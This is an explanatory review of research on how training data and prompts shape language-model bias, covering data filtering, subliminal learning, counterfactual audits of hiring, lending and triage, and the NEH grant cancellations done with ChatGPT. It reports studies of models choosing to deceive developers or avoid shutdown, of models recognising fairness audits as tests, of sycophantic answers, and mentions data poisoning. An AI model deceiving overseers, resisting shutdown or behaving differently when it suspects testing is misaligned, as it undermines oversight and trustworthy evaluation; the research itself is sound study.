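In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from almost no medical text. They wanted ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of models and used medicine as a stand-in. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a web corpus. In one version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder, and in another they left the tokens in but did not train the model to predict them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

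The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. A language model also graded their answers to health questions that consumers commonly search for, and rated them about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

The effect of removing medical text grew with model size. For the largest models, training on unfiltered text could reach the same skill at predicting medical articles as training on filtered text, with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Greater size therefore did not help the models in this experiment make up for the missing text by drawing on related subjects.

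O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Deep Ignorance*, where they filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models' knowledge of that subject fell sharply, while their general scores stayed about the same. They could still use the removed information when it was in the prompt, much as a relevant document helped the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested on rare facts.

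Researchers can further check cause and effect by restoring the data they removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that protein models trained without viral sequences did worse on tests involving viral proteins, and that further training on the withheld sequences closed the gap.

All three experiments removed all the material on a subject that their filters could find. A web corpus usually contains some documents about a rare disease, but these results do not show how many are enough.

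### Medical literature and opioid prescribing

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) tested whether replacing general web text with carefully chosen medical sources could reduce bias. Their medical corpus, HC4, contains 89 billion tokens, mostly from scientific articles, with some clinical guidelines and medical reference pages. They trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) separately on HC4 and on equal amounts of two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, producing nine models with 124 to 179 million parameters each.

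For the test, they took descriptions of patients in pain from medical exam questions, cut each one off after the mention of pain, and added a phrase such as "He was prescribed". They then compared the probability of each drug name when the description included the patient's ethnicity, age group or gender with its probability when that detail was missing. Their score for each group is

$$\text{NBPS} = M_{\text{over}} - M_{\text{under}}$$

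where $M_{\text{over}}$ is the number of drugs whose probability rose significantly when the prompt mentioned the group, and $M_{\text{under}}$ is the number whose probability fell significantly. With nine opioids on the list, the score for opioids can range from -9 to +9.

The scores for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native show how much the pattern varied:

| Architecture | HC4 (medical) | SlimPajama (web) | FineWeb (web) |
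|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | -3 | -1 | -9 |
| Llama-3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | +6 | -5 | -3 |

For this group, the architecture seems to matter at least as much as the corpus. All three Llama-3 models had high positive scores and all three GPT-2 models had negative ones, regardless of the training text. The results for elderly patients follow the corpus more closely. All three architectures had negative opioid scores after training on HC4 (-2, -4 and -2), while the scores after training on SlimPajama were +3, 0 and +5.

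Training on the medical corpus, HC4, did not remove demographic differences. Mentioning ethnicity in a prompt reduced drug probabilities in fewer cases than with the web corpora, but increased them in more. The HC4 models did better on a standard test of general bias, in which models continued sentences about named people. They wrote more neutral text about ethnic groups and showed no significant shift in tone for either gender. A developer who ran only that test might have concluded that the medical corpus had removed the differences.

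The score has weaknesses as a measure of prescribing. It counts every statistically significant change equally, whether a drug became slightly more likely or three times as likely. It also treats the prompt without the demographic detail as the neutral standard, although nobody established which treatment was right for each patient. Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the models differed in more than their training data. Some of the differences among the nine models may also be due to chance, given the variation between seeds that Yahia and colleagues found.

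Yahia and colleagues found that bias shifted in a similar way in 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mix of data. Their two main tests use pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and measure how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Whichever source they removed from that corpus, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance rose on one test and the score for stereotypes about religion rose on the other.

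Filtering for quality was no more dependable. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. So if a supplier states that it trained a model on curated data, the hospital still knows little about which groups the model treats differently, and would have to test the model on its own task separately for each group.

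### Effects of seemingly unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, the altered text had an obvious connection to the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that lacked this connection, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with open models. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and train a "student" model, usually a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" more often than before training, although the word never appeared in its training examples.

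Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. One student model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time when the system prompt matched the one from training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt.

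Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning after training the whole of a small model with 160 million parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting values, training corpora, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Across architectures, 14% did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for three animals. The two results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for rare, small effects.

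The signal in the numbers can be quite simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their overall frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% survived in a set of larger OLMo models. The effect can also extend beyond the trait the researchers chose. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences for similar animals, colours or cities often rise too, sometimes by more than the teacher's own preference.

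These experiments show that reading the training data may not be enough to predict what a model will learn from it. This matters most when a supplier trains a model on another model's outputs, because the new model may pick up traits that nobody can find by searching the text. However, the experiments concern trivial preferences, and none shows a clinical bias passing from one model to another.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when acting as an AI system. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first used ordinary web text, the second had most discussion of AI filtered out, the third had extra documents describing AI systems that behaved badly, and the fourth had extra documents describing AI systems that behaved well. The extra documents made up about 1% of the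 training data. The test questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding being shut down.

The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. These documents described situations like those in the questions, so the team also tested questions for which it had written no documents. On those, the documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the documents about badly behaved AI made no difference.

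Some of this effect remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, whereas an evaluator who knew only the pretraining data would probably have expected it to do worse. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so a description of the original web corpus could leave out the documents that mattered most.

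Someone could also deliberately plant false medical claims in text that developers are likely to collect, which is known as data poisoning.

### From small models to deployed ones

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones a hospital would use, and a change in the data that helps a small model can hurt a larger one. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on samples of web text, with and without common quality filters. The smallest model did better with most of the filters, but given enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better without any of them. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because scrambled text still shows which words appear together, such as "Paris" and "France".

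This does not contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that a medical filter had a greater effect on larger models. A quality filter removes poor documents on every subject, which a large model can still learn something from, while a medical filter removes most of the information on one subject. An evaluator should therefore ask what kind of text a developer removed before applying a result from small models to a large one.

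Kim and colleagues report one larger trial, with a 30-billion-parameter model. In a late stage of pretraining, a version with filtered web text reached 74.3% on MMLU, a broad exam, after 200 billion tokens. The standard version reached 75.6% after about 2 trillion. They did not report a run on 200 billion tokens of unfiltered text, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in tokens was due to the filter.

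Researchers rely on small models largely because of cost. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

Another limitation is how researchers score the models. Kim, Maslenkova, Yahia and their colleagues mainly studied the probabilities that models assign to given words or answers, often before any post-training. A hospital's model follows instructions and may write out many steps of reasoning before it rates a patient. Yahia and colleagues did follow models of up to 13 billion parameters through post-training and found that overall stereotype scores stayed fairly stable. In smaller models, individual preferences could move either way. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. Tice and colleagues did not include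 the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models, so their results don't show how much of the effect would survive it.

Few of the experiments involve a high-stakes decision. The opioid study comes closest to triage, but its models have fewer than 200 million parameters and complete a sentence rather than assess a patient. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that some of the sensitivity to ethnicity, age and gender would diminish in larger models, but leave testing this to organisations with the resources to train such models.

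## Audits of decisions about people

A counterfactual audit changes one detail of a case and compares the model's decisions. It tests the finished model that people would use, and the auditor does not need access to the training data. Economists have long tested employers in the same way, by sending out invented job applications that are identical except for the name.

### Measuring the effect of one detail

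*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example from a loan-approval task. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

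One such pair proves little, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. The researchers therefore tested 2,500 applications. Let $x_i^{+}$ be the version of application $i$ with a minority religion and $x_i^{-}$ the version with the majority religion, and let $M(x)$ be 1 if the model approves application $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. The audit estimates the difference between the two approval rates:

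$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[M(x_i^{+}) - M(x_i^{-})\right] = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b$ is the number in which the model approves only the minority version, and $c$ is the number in which it approves only the majority version. Pairs with the same decision on both versions cancel out.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. For example, $b = 224$ and $c = 131$ would give this result, since $(224 - 131)/2{,}500 \approx 0.037$. If religion had no effect, the pairs with different decisions should split roughly evenly, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven. A small average difference can accompany many changed decisions. In this example, the decision changes in 355 pairs, and in 131 of them it changes against the group that benefits on average.

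If the edited version also reads more fluently or implies a different career, the audit's estimate includes the effects of those differences. Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to write the edits and another to check them, and the check removed 42% of the details they had planned to test. Some odd cases remained, including a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

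### Influences missing from the explanations

Auditors usually decide in advance which details to change, so they find only the influences they thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model read 30 cases from each task and suggest details that might matter. They tested these suggestions on seven models from 2025, which judged job, loan and university applicants. When a detail changed the decisions significantly, they checked the model's written reasoning. They classed the influence as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision had changed. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of those responses.

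The unmentioned effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. These results overlap considerably because the same model could show a gender effect once when the researchers changed the pronouns and again when they changed the first name. The search also found effects that an audit of only race and gender would have missed. Google's two Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application suggested good English (3.5 and 4.8 points) or had a formal tone (3.3 and 4.4 points).

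Models differed in how much their explanations disclosed. In one test related to race, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. This makes Grok's decisions easier to monitor, but it does not mean that race affected them less. The researchers also counted an explanation as a mention if it noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant, as Grok's often did in loan cases.

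In a test where a Gemma model was instructed to favour certain applicants without saying so, the method detected 85% of the hidden preferences. It can therefore miss some influences, as well as any that the language model never suggests. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's explanations. A bank employee reviewing the rejected application would have read a sensible remark about debt and had no reason to suspect that the applicant's religious affiliation mattered.

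### Emergency patients

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, applied the same idea to emergency care. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The study used 1,000 cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions. One version had no personal label, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or high-income. Nine models produced over 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers work.

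The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) also highlights this result in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients labelled as high-income.

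A difference in care between groups does not by itself show which group is worse off, because more care is not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment may distract from a physical illness. Omar and colleagues therefore used two baselines, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). One was the same model's answer to the version without a label, which isolates the label's effect. The other came from physicians and helps to show whether the model was recommending too much or too little. Identical treatment is not always the right standard, because some labels carry medical information. Homelessness, for instance, affects whether a patient can be discharged safely.

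*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures. OpenAI has since released several more models, and this result may not apply to them.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied how accurate triage ratings are and whether they depend on race and sex. They conclude that language models handle missing data and distribution shift (a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is used on) better than conventional machine learning does. In one test, they trained conventional systems on 689 patients from a Korean hospital and tested them on 580 from another. In a second test, they used American records from MIMIC-IV-ED, with 10,000 patients from 2014 to 2016 for training and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019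 for testing, and deliberately included incomplete records in the sample.

The share of patients whose urgency level each system predicted exactly was:

| System | Korean hospitals | American records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.4% | 58.6% |
| XGBoost | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| BioBERT with a small neural network | 48.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 71.8% | 67.8% |

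The zero-shot results only partly support the conclusion. In the Korean test, GPT-4o did best among the systems that did not use retrieved cases, where the others had little training data and were tested at a new hospital. On the American records, it was the least accurate of the five. It rated 31.8% of those patients as less urgent than the nurses had, compared with 18.8% for the system built on BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. The nurses' ratings contain errors, so some of these disagreements may not be the systems' mistakes.

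Logistic regression and XGBoost also lacked the patient's main complaint, because they could not process text. GPT-4o's advantage over them in Korea may therefore come partly from having more information. GPT-4o's best results required 40 past cases in the prompt, which is not zero-shot use, and a hospital with such cases could also train a system on them.

GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy was much higher, at 78.7%, on practice cases from the official handbook for the American triage scale. Those cases are described more fully than hospital records. They are also publicly available, so they may have been in the model's training data. A hospital that tested only on the handbook cases would have overestimated the model's accuracy in practice.

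For the bias audit, Lee, Shang and colleagues created versions of 205 patients from the public part of the American dataset, using every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. After they dropped patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 versions remained. With a plain prompt, race significantly affected the ratings of five of the seven models. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race, sex or their combination.

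A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning narrowed that gap in GPT-4o mini from 0.66 to 0.23 levels. In the accuracy tests, however, GPT-4o's exact matches on the American records fell from 56.8% to 51.0% with such a prompt. The models and samples differ, so the figures do not measure a trade-off directly, but they show that a hospital should check accuracy again after changing a prompt to reduce bias.

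### Picking the better applicant

A model that chose applicants at random would treat every group equally but would not reliably pick the better-qualified applicant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two abilities separately. Criterion validity means choosing the better-qualified applicant when there is one, and discriminant validity means treating two applicants as equal when they differ only in irrelevant details.

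Real hiring records rarely reveal who was the best applicant, so the researchers made pairs of résumés with a known answer. For each of 186 advertised jobs, they had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They created weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding qualifications the advertisement listed as preferred. For equally qualified pairs, they reworded the résumé and gave each copy a different signal of race and gender. The model being tested could choose either applicant or decline to choose.

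For pairs in which Claude had written the résumés, a selection of the nine models chose the better applicant this often:

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

Most models erred mainly by declining to choose between applicants. For the median model, only 7% of errors were choices of the weaker applicant. This explains why Llama 3.3 70B did worse than a coin toss when the applicants were one qualification apart, and why it was right 96% of the time on equally qualified software engineers, where declining to choose was the correct answer. A model that called every pair a tie would pass any test of equal treatment but would not help an employer choose.

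When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they tended to choose White men least often, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training intended to remove bias against minorities had overcorrected in some models.

In each constructed pair, the better applicant has everything the weaker one has and more. Real hiring decisions are harder because employers usually have to weigh different strengths against each other. On anonymised résumés from an online forum, criterion validity was 9 percentage points lower on average.

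Newer models can also perform poorly on less artificial cases. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,759 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from a public dataset that labels each pair as a fit or not. The chance that a pair labeled a fit got a higher score than a pair labeled not a fit was 0.65 for Luna and 0.64 for Sol. Guessing would give 0.5. Mistakes in the labels could account for some of this weak performance. To find out how much, an employer would need labels it trusts for its own jobs.

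### One applicant and many employers

Audits normally examine one model at a time, but a job seeker applies to many employers. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least nine of them reject a given applicant is

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

because 11 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of decisions contain nine or ten rejections. If all ten employers use the same model and it always gives the same answer, they will all reject the same half of the applicants. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% in both situations, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

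*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how close different models come to this extreme. The study tested ten open models from ten developers, each in its base version (after pretraining only) and its post-trained version. The model saw a vacancy and two applicants and chose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal age. They created 760 contests across 76 occupations, with eight versions of each, and ran every version 20 times.

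An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models 17.3%. Much of the increase probably reflects better judgement. Post-trained models gave more weight to skills, job titles and degrees, so they agreed more often on which applicant was weaker.

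Among post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Ability cannot explain these differences, because every group had the same set of skills, job titles and degrees. The average rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger applicants. The effect of age is hard to isolate, because an older applicant with the same job title as a younger one has taken longer to reach it, and a model may treat slow progress as a sign of lower ability. That would still disadvantage older applicants, but it would be a different problem from bias against age itself.

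The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the task. When Bone and colleagues asked models to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, the rates for post-trained models were between 47% and 55%, although older applicants again did worse. The 17.3% figure is therefore not a forecast for the labour market. It also comes from comparing only two applicants, while a real vacancy may attract hundreds.

Human employers discriminate too, but not all in the same way. In a large 2022 field experiment cited by Bone and colleagues, American employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, and the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may be treated fairly by another, but this becomes less likely if many employers rely on models with the same bias. An employer cannot tell whether other firms' models share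 its model's bias by auditing its own model, so Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators compare models across firms using a standard test.

### How the design of an audit affects its result

Audits of language models have disagreed about which groups the models favour. Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, FairFund-Bench, suggested an explanation. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications, with names as the only signal of race and gender.

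The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applications with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage that Lukk had reported. Extra data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places, but only in hiring. For triage rankings, the study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than 0.23 places, so it could have missed a penalty of the size reported for charitable aid.

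These results conflict with some of the earlier ones. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the difference between Black and White names at -0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. They would easily have detected the effects of around 3 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, which mostly answered without written reasoning, and used applications based on only 12 profiles for each type of decision. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. They did not test age, so their results do not contradict the finding about older applicants.

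The order of the applications appeared to matter at least as much as race or gender. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is really larger. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake an effect of position for one of race.

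The models also usually identified the most obvious audits as tests. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. In response to an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked all four equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings across names do not necessarily mask a preference. Equal rankings of otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

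To disguise the audit, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models then described only 2% of requests as tests of fairness or bias. When given a multiple-choice question, they described 70% this way, but they did the same for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. Including "a test of fairness" among the options seems to have suggested the answer.

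In one of the study's additional tests, which used reworded instructions, Black names initially appeared to lower the ratings by 0.32 points. The researchers traced this to an error in assigning names, which had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. They also added differences of known size to the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. It measured a difference of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

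Random variation is another source of false results. Ul Haq and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 unaltered résumés seven times, and drew up a shortlist of five for each of 11 jobs. On average, a single run left out 30% of Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of Sol's. When the researchers added a line stating or implying the applicant's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 24.5% and 50% of Luna's shortlisted applicants lost their places, and between 3.7% and 14.8% of Sol's. An auditor who ran each version only once might have blamed the added line for these changes, although rerunning the model on unaltered résumés had a similar effect.

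In the formula for $\Delta$, random changes add to both $b$ and $c$, so they tend to cancel out in the average, but not in a count of how many applicants lost their places. Neither GPT-6 model showed a significant average effect on scores or ranks, but this is weak evidence of fairness for Luna, because its scores varied so much that a small bias would be hard to detect. The instability is itself also unfair, since an applicant may miss an interview because of which run the employer happened to use.

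### Where a disparity comes from

An audit measures the final decision, which depends on pretraining, post-training and the prompt together. Suppose a model shortlists women 4 percentage points more often than equally qualified men. Pretraining may have produced this preference and post-training left it unchanged, or pretraining may have produced a 3-point preference for men that post-training shifted 7 points toward women. A supplier's hidden instruction to value diversity could also have caused the same shift. The audit result would be the same in all three cases.

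Researchers can learn more when a developer releases copies of the model from different stages of training. Bone and colleagues did this with Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The figures below show how much each characteristic changed the chance of an interview, in percentage points:

| Stage | Over 40 | Black | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | -5.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | -10.1 | -0.4 | +2.6 |
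| After preference training | -9.4 | -0.2 | +2.3 |
| Final model | -9.3 | -0.1 | +2.4 |

The penalty for older applicants roughly doubled during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The two later stages, which trained the model on preferences between responses and on tasks with checkable answers, changed little. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the model's use of applicants' qualifications the most. These results come from one model, and its base version is from Olmo 3 while the later versions are from Olmo 3.1, so they are not perfectly comparable.

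Post-training lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models, and by an average of 3.6 points across all ten. It could also hide the effects of pretraining. The base version of Gemma 3 was 7.1 points less likely to choose Black applicants, but the post-trained version was only 0.2 points less likely. An auditor with access only to the post-trained version would have found almost no effect of race and no evidence of the larger effect in the base version.

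Even comparing a model before and after post-training leaves some doubt about where a bias originated. The base version of IBM's Granite 4 showed no age penalty, while the post-trained version showed a penalty of 10 points. But the base version's choices had no clear relation to the applicants' skills. It may have learned an association between age and ability in pretraining but not applied it, because it could barely do the task. Post-training would then have brought out an existing bias while teaching the model to compare applicants.

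Outsiders can only hypothesize about what causes a closed model's preferences. Lee, Shang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the preferences for minority groups, and Castleman and colleagues suggest the same for hiring. This is plausible, since those preferences run counter to the usual disparities in healthcare, but neither team could compare the models before and after that training.

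Auditors can at least vary the prompt themselves. When asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step narrowed the gap in its triage ratings, the cause must have been either the new prompt or random variation. This does not show that the original prompt created the gap, because that prompt may only have exposed an association the model had learned in training.

A hospital that finds a disparity can try a new prompt and repeat the audit without knowing the cause. But it cannot predict how the supplier's next round of post-training will affect the disparity, so it would need to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

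## Trials and documented deployments

An audit measures a model's outputs under test conditions. In real use, the benefit or harm also depends on who asks the question, how they word it and what they do with the answer. Evidence of these effects comes from records of real use, such as those disclosed in lawsuits, and from trials that compare people who use a model with people who do not.

### ChatGPT and the US humanities grants

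The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching in subjects such as history and philosophy. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that year to cut spending, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued, and federal judge McMahon ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how officials used a general model to make funding decisions.

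The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable".

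For each grant, he gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Some of the projects that ChatGPT classed as related to DEI had no obvious connection with it:

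| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Designing a new pavilion for a whaling museum | It creates "an inclusive and impactful experience" |
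| Studying how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |

Fox copied these answers into the cancellation lists, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden administration were kept.

### How an undefined term gets its meaning

The prompt did not define DEI, so ChatGPT could interpret the term only through associations learned in training. Some of its explanations suggest what those associations were. The whaling museum's description included the word "inclusive", and ChatGPT's explanation repeats it. Another project would have digitised historical books with movable paper flaps, and ChatGPT linked it to DEI, saying it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A model that has often seen "inclusive" in texts about DEI may treat the word as a sign of DEI even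 when it describes a museum that welcomes visitors.

The words "at all" made this worse because even the weakest connection would count. Most humanities projects concern somebody's culture or history, so a model can link almost any of them to diversity. A "Yes" could therefore be a correct answer to Fox's question and still be a poor reason to cancel a grant. For example, a project to digitise African-American newspapers relates loosely to diversity, but Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not think it involved DEI.

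McMahon suggests that ChatGPT might instead have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible because training on human ratings can make a model more inclined to tell users what they seem to want to hear. But ChatGPT could have made this inference only if it had access to the earlier requests when answering each new one. A researcher could test these explanations by giving the same model version the same descriptions, once with a definition of DEI added to the prompt and once with the words "at all" removed. If the answer for the Albany house changed from "Yes" to "No" only when the prompt included a definition, that would suggest the undefined term was the main cause.

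A definition of DEI would not have saved every grant, because the officials themselves interpreted DEI broadly. One grant supported a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labourers. Fox testified that ChatGPT had classified it correctly, because the film was about marginalised female voices during the Holocaust. It is much harder to tell whether anyone at DOGE had a view on the concert recordings before ChatGPT classified them.

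### Who made the classification

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for the invented cases in a brief.

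Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediate step, which would imply that a person checked them afterwards, but the judge found no evidence of meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

McDonald objected to some of the explanations, although nobody had told him that they came from ChatGPT. On 1 April 2025, he wrote to Fox that DOGE should not cancel a project if its "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component. He acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. In the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model's explanations sounded sensible and concealed the influence of religion, whereas the explanations here were often visibly poor. An experienced official noticed but had no power to act on it, and human review of a model's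 answers protects people only if the reviewer can change the outcome.

### What the court decided

McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by discriminating against grantees for the viewpoints officials saw in their work and for their association with the previous administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and Congress had not given DOGE the authority to cancel the grants.

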